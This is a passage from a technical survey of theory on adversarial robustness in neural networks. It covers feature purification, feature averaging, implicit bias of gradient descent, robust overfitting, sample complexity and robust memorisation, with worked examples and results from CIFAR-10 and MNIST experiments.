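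Their Lemma 4.2 gives the damage from an FGM attack of radius τ. If l is the loss and W_h are the weights of neuron h, the loss rises by about

τ · |∂l/∂f| · ‖Σ W_h‖

where the sum runs over the neurons with open gates. If a neuron contains only one feature, its gate opens only when that feature is present. If it contains several, any one of them opens the gate, and the adversary can then also use the weights of the others. With voting weights of ±1, the length of the sum is always between √k and √d, or between 7 and 100 in the example. It reaches the lower value only if every neuron contains a single feature. This argument relies on the features being at right angles, which is impossible in a network that stores more features than it has dimensions.

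Theorem 4.3 applies the lemma to the two kinds of training. Suppose we divide the features into groups of m and give each neuron equal weights on all the features in one group. We can do this without changing any feature's total weight in the output, so the clean loss stays within a vanishing amount ψ of its minimum. The adversarial loss, however, exceeds its minimum by order τ√(mk). Many networks therefore minimise the clean loss, but only those in which almost all neurons contain a single feature also minimise the adversarial loss.

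This supports the idea that feature purification is a property of the adversarial loss, regardless of the optimiser. But it doesn't simply extend Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, because the two results cover different levels of sparsity. Xing and colleagues show that ψ vanishes if H·k³·m³ grows more slowly than d², where H is the number of neurons. They also require H to be much larger than d, so k must be below d^(1/3), while Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison begins just above d^(1/3).

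### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without class labels, using the task of classifying whether two inputs are views of the same object, such as two crops of one photograph. In Xing and colleagues' version, a similar pair has the same hidden vector z but different noise, while a dissimilar pair has two independent hidden vectors. The network turns each input into a vector, and a large dot product between the two vectors indicates a similar pair. The adversary may perturb only one of the inputs.

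Pure features are an advantage only for dissimilar pairs. Suppose the adversary makes an absent feature appear faintly in the first input. In a similar pair, the second input also lacks this feature, so the dot product hardly changes. But the second input in a dissimilar pair may contain the feature, and then the dot product does change. The adversary can make an absent feature appear much more easily if the neurons contain several features. Theorem 5.2 confirms this under some assumptions about how strongly the features leak into each other, but Xing and colleagues check these assumptions only by simulation. They also set the output layer by a fixed formula from the hidden layer instead of training it.

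In the simulation, d was 1,000, k was 10 and the network had 10,000 neurons. The attack raised the average loss on dissimilar pairs from 0.74 to 0.83 with one feature per neuron, and to 0.99 with ten. On similar pairs, the loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0008 regardless of the number of features.

### Passing robustness on to a new task

Adversarial training takes much more computation than clean training. Xing and colleagues cite a case in which ResNet-18, a small image network, needed 20 hours on one graphics processor instead of one hour. Reusing one adversarially trained network for many tasks would save a lot of computation, and Proposition 6.1 describes when this works. Suppose we keep the hidden layer of a pre-trained network and train a new output layer on clean data from another task. If the hidden neurons are pure and the new data come from the same dictionary, an attack raises the new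 task's loss only by an amount of order τ√k. For clean pre-training, Xing and colleagues prove that some networks with minimal clean loss lead to a much larger increase.

They tested this with ResNet-18, training a new last layer for CIFAR-10 each time. The attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Pre-training data | Pre-training method | New last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
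|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with labels | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, contrastive | Clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, with labels | Clean | 64.9% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, contrastive | Clean | 74.9% | 18.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial, with labels | Clean | 32.3% | 13.1% |
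| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial, contrastive | Clean | 77.4% | 15.0% |

When both stages used CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with a clean last layer kept most of its robustness. It scored only 6.6 points below the 49.5% that ordinary adversarial training of the whole network reached under PGD. Adversarial training of the last layer alone achieved little (second row), so the robustness has to come from the earlier layers.

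But CIFAR-10 is not a new task for a network that has already trained on it. With pre-training on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, two other sets of small photographs, accuracy under PGD was at most 18.5%. This is well above the near-zero figures for clean pre-training, but much less robustness carried over than with pre-training on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that the proposition requires the data sets to share a dictionary, and these don't.

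Another result suggests that purification alone may not be enough. Wen and Li proved in 2021 that random changes to the training inputs can also purify neurons in contrastive learning. Xing and colleagues used two changes that Wen and Li had highlighted, random cropping and colour distortion, but without adversarial training their contrastive network had only 0.4% accuracy under PGD. They argue that robustness at larger radii also needs higher gate thresholds, which adversarial training provides better. Another possible explanation is that the neurons were not purified, which they did not measure.

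### Does purification cost clean accuracy?

The two theories seem to disagree about whether robustness worsens performance on clean data. Allen-Zhu and Li's network has clean and robust errors that are both close to zero, whereas Xing and colleagues find that minimising the adversarial loss may raise the clean loss by an amount of order τ√k.

The difference is partly in what they measure. Allen-Zhu and Li count wrong predictions. Xing and colleagues, whose labels are partly random, measure the loss, which also depends on how confident the predictions are. Halving all of a network's outputs changes its loss but not its predictions.

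The τ√k figure for the increase in clean loss is also only an upper bound. The informal version of Xing and colleagues' theorem gives the increase as exactly of order τ√k, but the formal version proves only that it is no larger. The proof uses the fact that the clean loss cannot exceed the adversarial loss, and that the lowest adversarial loss is at most about τ√k above the lowest clean loss. So τ√k measures the harm that an attack does to a pure network, and the increase in clean loss may be much smaller. A rough calculation supports this. Shrinking the outputs by a small fraction s reduces the harm from attacks in proportion to s but raises the clean loss only in proportion to s². The best compromise has s of order τ√k, which raises the clean loss by an amount of order τ²k.

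Both theories assume radii for which τ√k goes to zero as d grows, so Allen-Zhu and Li can include τ√k in their o(1) terms. At realistic sizes, τ√k isn't necessarily small. It is 0.21 in the example with a radius of 0.03, but this shows up as the gated classifier's 17% robust error, not as clean error.

So the theories are compatible, and neither predicts a lasting loss of clean accuracy, but networks trained on photographs do have one. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, try to explain this loss with dense mixtures and the multi-view hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a class has several features that each identify it, and most images contain more than one. A car might be recognisable by its wheels or its headlights, but some photographs show only the wheels.

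They argue that adversarial training may learn one of these features and never learn the other. When a network starts to learn a second feature, its neurons still contain a large dense mixture, which gives the adversary a new way to attack. The network does better on images that show only the second feature but worse on images that show both, which it could already classify using the first.

Zhou and Pei illustrate this with a data set in which 60% of images show both features and 20% show only the second. With their chosen mixture strengths, learning the second feature reduces the average adversarial error by 0.04 on images that show only that feature, but raises it by 0.19 on images that show both (printed as 0.14 because of an arithmetic error). Learning it therefore makes the network worse overall. If the second feature's mixture were as weak as the first's, learning it would make the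 network better overall under the same formula, so the argument depends on numbers that nobody has measured in a real network. They also misread k as the number of image classes, but this doesn't affect the example because they choose the total weight of the mixture freely.

Their remedy is to start from a clean-trained network and train it adversarially to match the clean network's predictions, softened to be less confident. On CIFAR-10 this gave 83.45% clean accuracy and 56.80% under PGD, compared with 83.92% and 51.71% for standard adversarial training, so it improved robustness but did not recover the lost clean accuracy. Starting from random weights instead lowered both of the method's figures by about one point. A version without the loss term that keeps predictions on clean and perturbed images similar reached 86.54% clean accuracy and 54.23% under PGD.

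A clean network's predictions don't always help. Zhou and Pei found that using them in LBGAT, an existing method, raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.8 points in a large network, but lowered both by about 6 points in ResNet-18. They suggest the predictions are too hard for a small network to learn. They measured accuracy and included pictures of what the networks learned, but didn't measure the mixtures or test whether the errors occur on images with only one feature. The gains could also come from the softened labels or the better starting point.

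## Which assumptions about the data decide the outcome

Clean training on sparse coding data produces an accurate but fragile network. On some other kinds of data, it produces a network about as robust as any classifier can be, and on others it fails for a different reason. Fragility has three possible causes. The data is the cause if no classifier is both accurate and robust at the given radius. The architecture is the cause if a robust classifier exists but no network of the chosen type can compute it, as with linear classifiers on sparse coding data. Gradient descent is the cause if a robust network of the chosen type fits the training data as well as the fragile one that training produces.

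### When every feature is active

Suppose that d = 10,000 again, but every entry of z is now normally distributed with standard deviation 0.01, and the label is still a vote with weights of ±1. On an input with margin 1, the linear classifier with the same weights withstands ℓ2 perturbations up to a radius of 0.01, as it did on sparse data, but now no classifier can do better. Shifting every coefficient by 0.0002 against the label changes the margin from 1 to −1 and gives an equally typical input with the opposite label. The two inputs are 0.02 apart, so no classifier can be right on both under perturbations of 0.01 or more.

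When the coefficients are Gaussian, gradient descent also learns the right weights. The average of yx points along Mw*, the direction of the dense mixtures, and no fixed direction correlates more strongly with a typical input. On sparse data, weights along Mw* make networks fragile.

Xing and colleagues' Lemma 4.2 leads to the same conclusion, although they assume that k is much smaller than d. When every feature is active, k equals d, so the lemma's lower limit of √k for pure neurons is the same as its upper limit of √d, and purification makes no difference.

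Density alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be, however. If every coefficient were exactly +0.01 or −0.01, without noise, a classifier could round each one to the nearer value before summing them. An adversary would then have to push about 50 coefficients past zero to cancel a margin of 1, which takes a perturbation of length 0.07. The linear rule is best for Gaussian coefficients because they take all values, leaving no gap for a threshold.

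A mixture of two Gaussian clouds, one per class, is also a robust case if the clouds are well-conditioned, meaning that they have about the same spread in every direction. The most accurate classifier is then linear, with weights that point from one centre to the other. This direction also keeps the boundary as far as possible from both centres.

When the data spread more in some directions than in others, the most accurate classifier can be fragile. Suppose the class centres lie 1 either side of the boundary in a direction with a spread of 0.5, and 0.1 either side of it in another direction with a spread of 0.01. The most accurate linear rule weights each direction by its distance divided by the squared spread, which gives weights of 4 and 1,000. This rule makes almost no errors on clean inputs, but a perturbation of about 0.1 can push a typical input across the boundary. A rule that used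 only the first direction would withstand perturbations of nearly 1 on an input at the centre, but would get 2.3% of clean inputs wrong. The fragility comes from the data together with the goal of low clean error, because even perfect optimisation would produce the fragile rule.

### Clustered data and averaged neurons

With more than two clusters, gradient descent can go wrong even on simple data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study inputs that belong to one of K clusters. In the notation of the sparse coding model, M has K orthogonal columns, the cluster centres, and exactly one entry of z is 1 while the rest are 0:

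x = M_j + ξ

Here j is equally likely to be any of the clusters. Some clusters form the positive class and the others the negative class, in roughly equal numbers. The noise is Gaussian and about as long as the centres. (The paper uses centres of length √d, but here all lengths are divided by √d so that the centres have length 1.)

One robust classifier finds the nearest cluster centre and outputs that cluster's class. Any two centres are √2 apart, so an adversary needs a perturbation of about 0.71, half that distance, to move a typical input closer to another centre. A two-layer ReLU network with one gated neuron per cluster can withstand perturbations up to a constant fraction of that size.

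Gradient descent instead learns what Li and colleagues call feature averaging. They train the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, starting from very small random values. They prove in Theorem 4.5 that every positive neuron ends up close to a multiple of the sum of all positive centres, and every negative neuron close to the same multiple of the sum of all negative centres. The biases stay close to zero, so no useful gates form.

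After the first step, every positive neuron is active on every positive training example. Training then adds a small multiple of each example to the weights of all these neurons, and the size of that multiple depends on the example's current loss. Li and colleagues prove that the losses stay nearly equal across examples, so all the centres in a class are added to each neuron's weights at the same rate.

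The averaged network is almost always right on clean data, because an input from a positive cluster produces a reading of about 1 in the positive neurons and about 0 in the negative ones. With K = 10 clusters, an adversary can subtract 0.1 of each positive centre and add 0.1 of each negative one, which brings both readings to 0.5, so the classes tie. This perturbation has a length of 1/√K, or 0.32. With two clusters, the averaged network's radius is 0.71, which matches the best network's, but with 1,000 clusters it is 22 times smaller than the best.

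An averaged neuron has no dominant feature, unlike a neuron with a dense mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li measure purification by the cosine of the angle between a neuron's weights before and after adversarial training, and suggest a value of at least about 0.8 for most neurons. Turning an average of five centres into one of them would give a cosine of only 0.45, so adversarial training would have to rebuild the neuron, not just purify it.

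Li and colleagues also ran adversarial training on synthetic data with K = 10 and d = 3,072. The training partly separated the features and made the network much more robust. The best training radius they found was 40 in their units, close to half the distance between two centres (39.2).

The theorem's conditions are strict. The proof uses an attack of length at least 4/√K, which is below the best possible radius of 0.71 only if there are more than 32 clusters. It also requires d to be at least of order K¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵ for 33 clusters. But averaging also occurred in the experiments with 10 clusters. It persisted when the researchers raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000, so a shortage of data is not the cause. It also persisted when the centres differed in length or were very slightly correlated. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging does depend on small starting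 weights and a small learning rate.

### Why small weights favour averages

Two earlier results reach a similar verdict by looking at where training ends, not at its individual steps. They concern gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. For many networks, including two-layer ReLU networks, researchers had already shown that once gradient flow classifies the training set correctly, its weights settle into a direction that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem:

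minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

The solution of such a constrained problem must satisfy the KKT conditions, though other points may satisfy them too. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, every two-layer ReLU network satisfying these conditions is fragile, even though much more robust networks classify the same data correctly. This holds for any starting weights, as long as the training loss goes to zero. For a given data set, the same perturbation also works against every network that gradient flow might reach, which offers one explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

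Minimising the weights doesn't necessarily keep inputs far from the decision boundary. Suppose a class has five orthogonal centres of length 1 and the network has to output 1 on each. For a neuron with hidden weights w and output weight v, the smallest possible weight penalty is |v|·‖w‖. One neuron whose weights are the sum of the centres has a penalty of √5, or about 2.2, while five pure neurons, one per centre, have a total penalty of 5. A preference for small weights therefore favours the averaged solution and works against robustness here. This calculation compares only two candidates, while the theorem covers every network that satisfies the conditions.

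Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro extended the argument from single points to K clusters in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). The cluster centres need only be nearly orthogonal, with the cosine between any two at most of order 1/K. As Min and Vidal summarise the result in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow generalises well but fails under small perturbations, even though a much more robust network of the same kind exists. With centres of length 1, perturbations of order 1/√K are enough to fool the trained network, while the robust one withstands perturbations of constant size.

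This result describes the limit of infinitely long training and doesn't give the neurons' weights. Min and Vidal conjectured that these weights are averages of the centres, and Li and colleagues proved this for fixed output weights and a finite number of training steps. In all these results, the data allow a robust classifier and the architecture can express it, so the lack of robustness comes from gradient descent.

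### Finer labels

If averaging happens because all the clusters in a class share a label, giving each cluster its own label should prevent it. Li and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.7 that it does. They train a network to predict which of the K clusters an input belongs to, and only afterwards add up the predicted probabilities for each class. Each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations up to a constant radius, which is the best possible order. The proof requires much longer training, about K⁸/η steps at learning rate η instead of about 1/η.

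Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that also predicts the cluster labels almost perfectly but fails at a perturbation radius of order 1/√K. Each of its neurons contains one centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. The bias of gradient descent helps when the labels are finer, because training finds the robust network instead of this one.

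The researchers tested the idea with ResNet-18 networks on photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST). For CIFAR-10, they trained one network only to tell the first five classes from the last five. They trained another on all ten classes, then combined its outputs into the same two groups. For MNIST, the two groups were odd and even digits. On both data sets, the network trained with ten labels kept more accuracy under PGD as the ℓ2 radius grew. The researchers also retrained the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network. With two labels, the new neurons aligned about equally with the average representations of all five classes in their group, whereas with ten labels each aligned mainly with one class.

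These experiments support the prediction but don't show that averaging is the main reason photograph classifiers are fragile. The ten labels also give the network more information about each image, which could improve robustness in other ways. Finer labels are also far from sufficient, since Xing and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was trained on clean images with all ten labels and still failed almost completely under PGD. Averaging may still occur within classes such as "dog", which contain many kinds of image, but the ten-label experiments don't test this.

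### A different activation on the same data

Clean training can also succeed on clustered data without finer labels if the neurons have a different activation function. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, use the same kind of data, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) with orthogonal centres of length 1. They prove that no classifier can be robust beyond a radius of √2/2, about 0.71. They also show that the classifier with the lowest clean error is nearly a nearest-centre rule and comes very close to this limit when d is large, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict on these data.

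They then train two-layer networks with a polynomial ReLU, whose neurons have the form

v · ReLU(⟨w, x⟩)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

For p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For larger p and an input of length 1, it multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron therefore responds much less to inputs only loosely aligned with it. According to Theorem 1, for p > 2 and clusters with little spread, gradient flow on clean data comes close to a network with one pure feature per centre, which withstands perturbations almost up to 0.71.

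To see why p has to exceed 2, suppose that early in training, when its weights are still small, a positive neuron has cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 with two positive centres. Each centre pulls the neuron towards itself with a strength proportional to the cosine raised to the power p − 1.

- With an ordinary ReLU, both centres have equal strength, so the smaller cosine catches up and the neuron becomes an average.
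- With p = 2, the strengths are in the ratio 2 to 1, like the cosines, so their ratio stays the same.
- With p = 3, the ratio is 4 to 1. The nearer centre increases its lead until the neuron aligns with it alone.

Whether averaging needs less total weight also depends on which side of this value p falls. One neuron that averages n centres needs a total weight of n^(p/2), while a separate neuron for each centre brings the total to n, so averaging needs less weight below p = 2 and more above it.

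In an experiment with 12 positive clusters, 8 negative clusters and 2,000 dimensions, the network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. An ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer version of it, a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to find a robust solution. The linear classifier fails because no linear rule can withstand perturbations much larger than 1/√K on these data. The ReLU network can express a robust solution, but gradient descent doesn't find it. The activation with p = 3 helps because it changes which solution gradient descent finds.

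The proof doesn't yet cover ordinary random starting weights. It requires each cluster centre to have at least one neuron that starts clearly closer to that centre than to any other in the same class, but random weights in high dimension are almost equally far from all the centres. The starting weights must also be extremely small, with a scale of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰, ignoring constants, for 20 clusters and a spread of 0.1. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still reached the robust classifier, but large starting weights could leave adversarial examples.

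The remedy also depends on each input having only one feature. On sparse coding data, where an input can combine several features, an activation with p = 3 could misclassify even unperturbed inputs, just as cubing the coefficients can.

### Strong sparse and weak dense features

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2024) consider another kind of data, in which each class has a strong feature that appears in few places and a weak feature that appears in many. A linear example shows how clean training can make a classifier rely on the weak feature. Suppose every input is yv, where y is the label and v has one coordinate equal to 1 and 10,000 coordinates equal to 0.02. Every gradient step is then a multiple of v, so a linear classifier that starts from zero always has weights proportional to v. With weights equal to v, the strong coordinate contributes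 1 to the output and the weak ones together contribute 4.

If an adversary shifts every coordinate by 0.025 against the label, the output falls by 5.025 and the prediction changes. A classifier that used only the strong coordinate would withstand any shift below 1, which is about 40 times as large. Both rules classify clean inputs perfectly, so the vulnerability in this example comes from the bias of gradient descent.

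The outcome also depends on the norm. In ℓ2, the rule that uses all the coordinates is more robust, with a radius of 2.24 compared with 1 for the rule that uses only the strong coordinate. The same trained classifier can therefore be the most robust possible in one norm and very fragile in another.

Adversarial training also works differently on these data. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the attack changes each weak coordinate from 0.02 to −0.03, so training on the perturbed inputs lowers the weights on these coordinates until the classifier stops relying on them. This removes a whole feature, whereas purification removes only a small part of each feature. Training removes the whole feature when the fragile part of the network is a separate feature, and purifies when the fragile part is a small addition to useful features.

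### How fast gradient descent reaches a robust solution

Even when clean training leads to a robust network in the limit, it may take a long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a very small case. The data are two points on a line, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive one. The network has two ReLU neurons:

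f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0 from almost any starting weights that classify both points correctly, but only at a rate of 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

Once each neuron responds to only one of the two points, the boundary lies at

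x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The boundary's distance from its best position is a ratio. Its numerator settles at a constant C that depends on the starting weights. Its denominator grows only like ln(t), where t is the number of training steps, because the loss is exponential and the gradient shrinks as the outputs grow. Halving the remaining error therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If C and the learning rate are both 1, the boundary is about 0.07 from its best position after a million steps and 0.036 after a trillion. The paper's simulations showed the same slow rate with several common ways of choosing the starting weights.

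Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to have the same problem. The rate is too slow for reaching the exact optimum, but in the example with C = 1, the network has 93% of the best possible radius after a million steps. An averaged ReLU network on 1,000 clusters has less than 5% of the best possible radius, and training for longer doesn't help. Slow convergence is a serious problem mainly when the starting weights are badly unbalanced, because C is then large.

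They also point out that Min and Vidal's positive result concerns gradient flow and so leaves out the effect of taking discrete steps. But the two results also use different losses. Min and Vidal use the square loss, under which the weights stop growing once the outputs match the labels. In the two-point example, the boundary would then stop at a position that depends on the starting weights and never reach 0 exactly. If the starting weights are tiny, this remaining error is tiny too, which may be one reason Min and Vidal's theorem requires such small starting weights.

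### The assumptions side by side

The table lists what changes when one assumption is dropped. The first two rows start from the sparse coding model, the middle rows start from clustered data, and the last row concerns two points on a line.

| Assumption | What happens without it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few features are active in each input | If all are active with Gaussian values, a linear rule is already as robust as possible and purification has no role | Calculation based on Xing and colleagues |
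| Active features have a minimum size | Any gate cuts off some features that are present | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Each class contains many clusters | With one cluster per class, averaging does no harm | Calculation based on Li and colleagues |
| Labels give only the class | With cluster labels, neurons learn single centres and the radius reaches the best possible order | Li and colleagues |
| Centres are exactly orthogonal and equally long | Averaging persists with slight correlations or unequal lengths | Li and colleagues |
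| Starting weights and learning rate are small | The averaging result no longer applies, but large starting weights can cause fragility themselves | Li and colleagues; Min and Vidal |
| The activation is an ordinary ReLU | With a polynomial ReLU of degree above 2, clean training is nearly as robust as possible | Min and Vidal |
| Training can continue without limit | The boundary is still off by an amount of order 1/ln(t) after t steps | Smorodinsky and colleagues |

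## When robustness on the training set carries over to new data

A large network adversarially trained on photographs can learn to resist almost every attack on its training images and still fail on about half of new images when they are attacked. The sparse coding theorems don't describe this kind of failure.

### The gap and robust overfitting

The robust generalisation gap measures this difference:

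gap = robust accuracy on the training set − robust accuracy on new data

Researchers estimate both terms under the same attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses ten steps of PGD.

In robust overfitting, adversarial training beyond some point keeps improving robustness on the training set but reduces it on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this is common in adversarial training, whereas ordinary deep networks overfit surprisingly little. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, stopping training early lowered the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD method performed as well as the best methods of the time.

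More recent results suggest the gap is still large. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 to 99.57% robust accuracy on the training images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. For a similar network and the same radius, *Generalist++* (2025) reports 87.32% accuracy on clean test images, 49.01% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.11% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The gap of about 50 points is approximate because the networks and training runs differ, but Schmidt and colleagues found about the same gap in 2018.

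Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems assume that the number of training examples is polynomial in d and large enough for averages over the training set to be close to averages over all data. Under this assumption, a network that resists attacks on the training set also resists them on new inputs, so the theorems can't explain the gap between training and test robustness on photographs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews several other proposed explanations, including a shortage of data, the size of network that robustness requires and the course of training.

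### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues study the shortage of data with two Gaussian clouds, one per class:

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is the centre of the positive class and has length √d. The noise is independent in each coordinate, with a standard deviation σ of up to order d^(1/4). A classifier that uses yx from a single training example (x, y) as its weight vector has a clean error below 1%.

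Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. On a new input, the one-example classifier's output times the true label has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But its weights include the noise from the training example, so their absolute values add up to about 41,000. An adversary who shifts every input coordinate by 0.25 can therefore change the output by about 10,000, which gives a robust error of about one half.

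The same classifier is very robust on its own training example. The noise in the weights exactly matches the noise in that input, so the output is about 260,000 and an adversary would have to shift every coordinate by more than 6 to change the prediction. The robust generalisation gap is therefore large, even though the classifier is linear and was trained without gradient descent.

Averaging yx over more training examples cancels the noise. For an ℓ∞ radius τ of up to 1/4, the average is robust once the number of training examples N reaches order τ²√d. In the earlier example, three training examples are enough for a robust error below 1%. With d = 100 million and σ scaled up to 50, one training example still gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but robustness requires about 120.

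Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning method can do much better. If θ is random and N is below order τ²√d / log d, every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half. With N examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of the centre is about √N/σ in size. If this is smaller than τ, the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one, which removes all the information about the classes that the training set provided. The adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, because one perturbation per class is enough.

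The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on whether the classifier can apply a threshold. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need up to about √d examples to be robust, ignoring logarithms. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. Thresholds can therefore reduce the data needed for robustness, as well as increase the perturbation radius that a classifier can withstand.

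The experiments fit this account. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy on new digits, only slightly below its robust accuracy on the training set. Adding a threshold layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Neither the theorem nor the experiments show how many images CIFAR-10 would need, because the theorem gives a rate for Gaussian data and the constants for photographs are unknown.

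### Memorising a ball around every training input

Li and Li ask how large a network must be to resist attacks on its training set without resisting them on new data. They assume that the inputs are bounded, that the two classes are more than 2τ apart, and that a network of moderate size classifies clean inputs correctly but is fragile. They then modify this network as follows:

- If x lies within τ of a training input, output that input's label.
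- Otherwise, output whatever the clean network outputs.

The balls around training inputs from different classes can't overlap, so the modified classifier is perfectly robust on the training set. On new inputs it behaves like the clean network and is just as fragile. A ReLU network can approximate the modified classifier by computing the distance to each training input, which takes about d parameters per input, and using two ReLU neurons to turn each distance into a soft switch. This adds about Nd parameters in total, up to logarithmic factors.

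| Classifier | Robust on the training set | Robust on new inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | No | poly(d) |
| Memorising | Yes | No | poly(d) + Õ(Nd) |
| Fully robust, worst case | Yes | Yes | At least exponential in d |

poly(d) means some fixed power of d, and Õ omits logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so Nd is about 154 million.

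The argument works only if most new inputs lie outside the memorised balls, which isn't among the listed assumptions. If the data contained only a few distinct inputs, all of them would appear in the training set, and memorising them would make the network robust on new data too. The condition probably holds for photographs.

The lower bound in the last row comes from Theorem 4.7. Li and Li prove that, for some data satisfying their assumptions, every ReLU network with fewer than exponentially many parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. The proof divides the input space into regions where the network is linear and bounds the number of labellings the network can produce. A network of moderate size can't produce enough labellings to be correct throughout the balls around all possible inputs.

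This is a worst case, and sparse coding data are much easier. The gated classifier has one pair of neurons per feature, which comes to about 2d² weights, or 200 million for d = 10,000. If a polynomial-sized network fails to become robust on sparse coding data, its size is therefore not the reason. No one knows whether photographs are closer to sparse coding data or to the worst case.

Li and Li trained networks of different widths to test the role of size. On CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy rose from 64.19% for the narrowest network to 79.82% at twice the width, 97.37% at five times and 99.57% at ten times. They report that the robust generalisation gap stayed large at first and then gradually shrank as the networks grew. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, small networks trained adversarially gave the same answer for every digit and reached only 11.70% robust training accuracy, although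 the same networks worked under clean training. The largest network reached 99.5%. These results support the claim that robust memorisation requires a larger network than clean accuracy does, but they don't show that full robustness on photographs requires an exponentially large one.

They also looked for the memorised balls by measuring how steeply the loss can rise near an image. After adversarial training, the loss was fairly flat within the training radius around training images and much steeper outside it. During training on CIFAR-10, the loss within the radius became flatter around training images but steeper around test images, as expected of the memorising classifier.

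A proven bound links the gap between robustness on the training set and on new data to this steepness around typical inputs. A larger training set hardly tightens the bound, because the steepness is multiplied by N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, this factor is about 0.996.

### Why gradient descent memorises

Gradient descent may not find a small memorising network even if one exists. To study training itself, Li and Li use inputs made of several patches, like the parts of a photograph. One patch contains the signal αyu, where u is a fixed direction of length 1 and α is the signal's strength. The other patches contain Gaussian noise at right angles to u.

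The network applies the same neurons to every patch. In the case treated in the proof, it cubes each neuron's reading and adds up the results. Leaving out a constant factor, its output multiplied by the true label is

y·f(x) = α³U + V

where U measures how much of the signal direction the network has learned, and V measures how well its weights match the noise in this particular input. The input is classified correctly if the total is positive.

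The adversary may change only the signal patch, and only along u. The radius is just below α, so an attack leaves a small remainder α − τ of the signal. The attacked total is (α − τ)³U + V. If 1% of the signal remains, cubing reduces its contribution to a millionth. Training then goes through three phases:

1. All the examples contain the same signal direction, so their gradients add up and U grows quickly until the network classifies clean inputs correctly.
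2. U almost stops growing. The clean loss is already small, and the attacked inputs contain too little signal to increase U much.
3. The attacked loss is still large, and the noise patches offer the only effective way to lower it. Each example's noise contributes to just one of the N terms in the average gradient, so V grows more slowly than U did, but it eventually becomes large enough to classify every attacked training input correctly.

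New inputs have different noise, so the memorised weights don't help with them. Theorem 5.9 shows that the clean test error and the robust training error both approach zero, while the robust test error is at least about one half.

Against this restricted adversary, a network whose weights point exactly along u would be perfectly robust, because a little of the signal always remains and the noise has no effect. A robust classifier therefore exists for this data and a small network can express it, so the failure comes from gradient descent on a finite training set. The perturbations in Allen-Zhu and Li's setting are too small to erase an active feature in this way. If the attack on patch data left half of the signal, the signal's contribution would fall only to an eighth, and training on adversarial examples could still make the network rely on it more.

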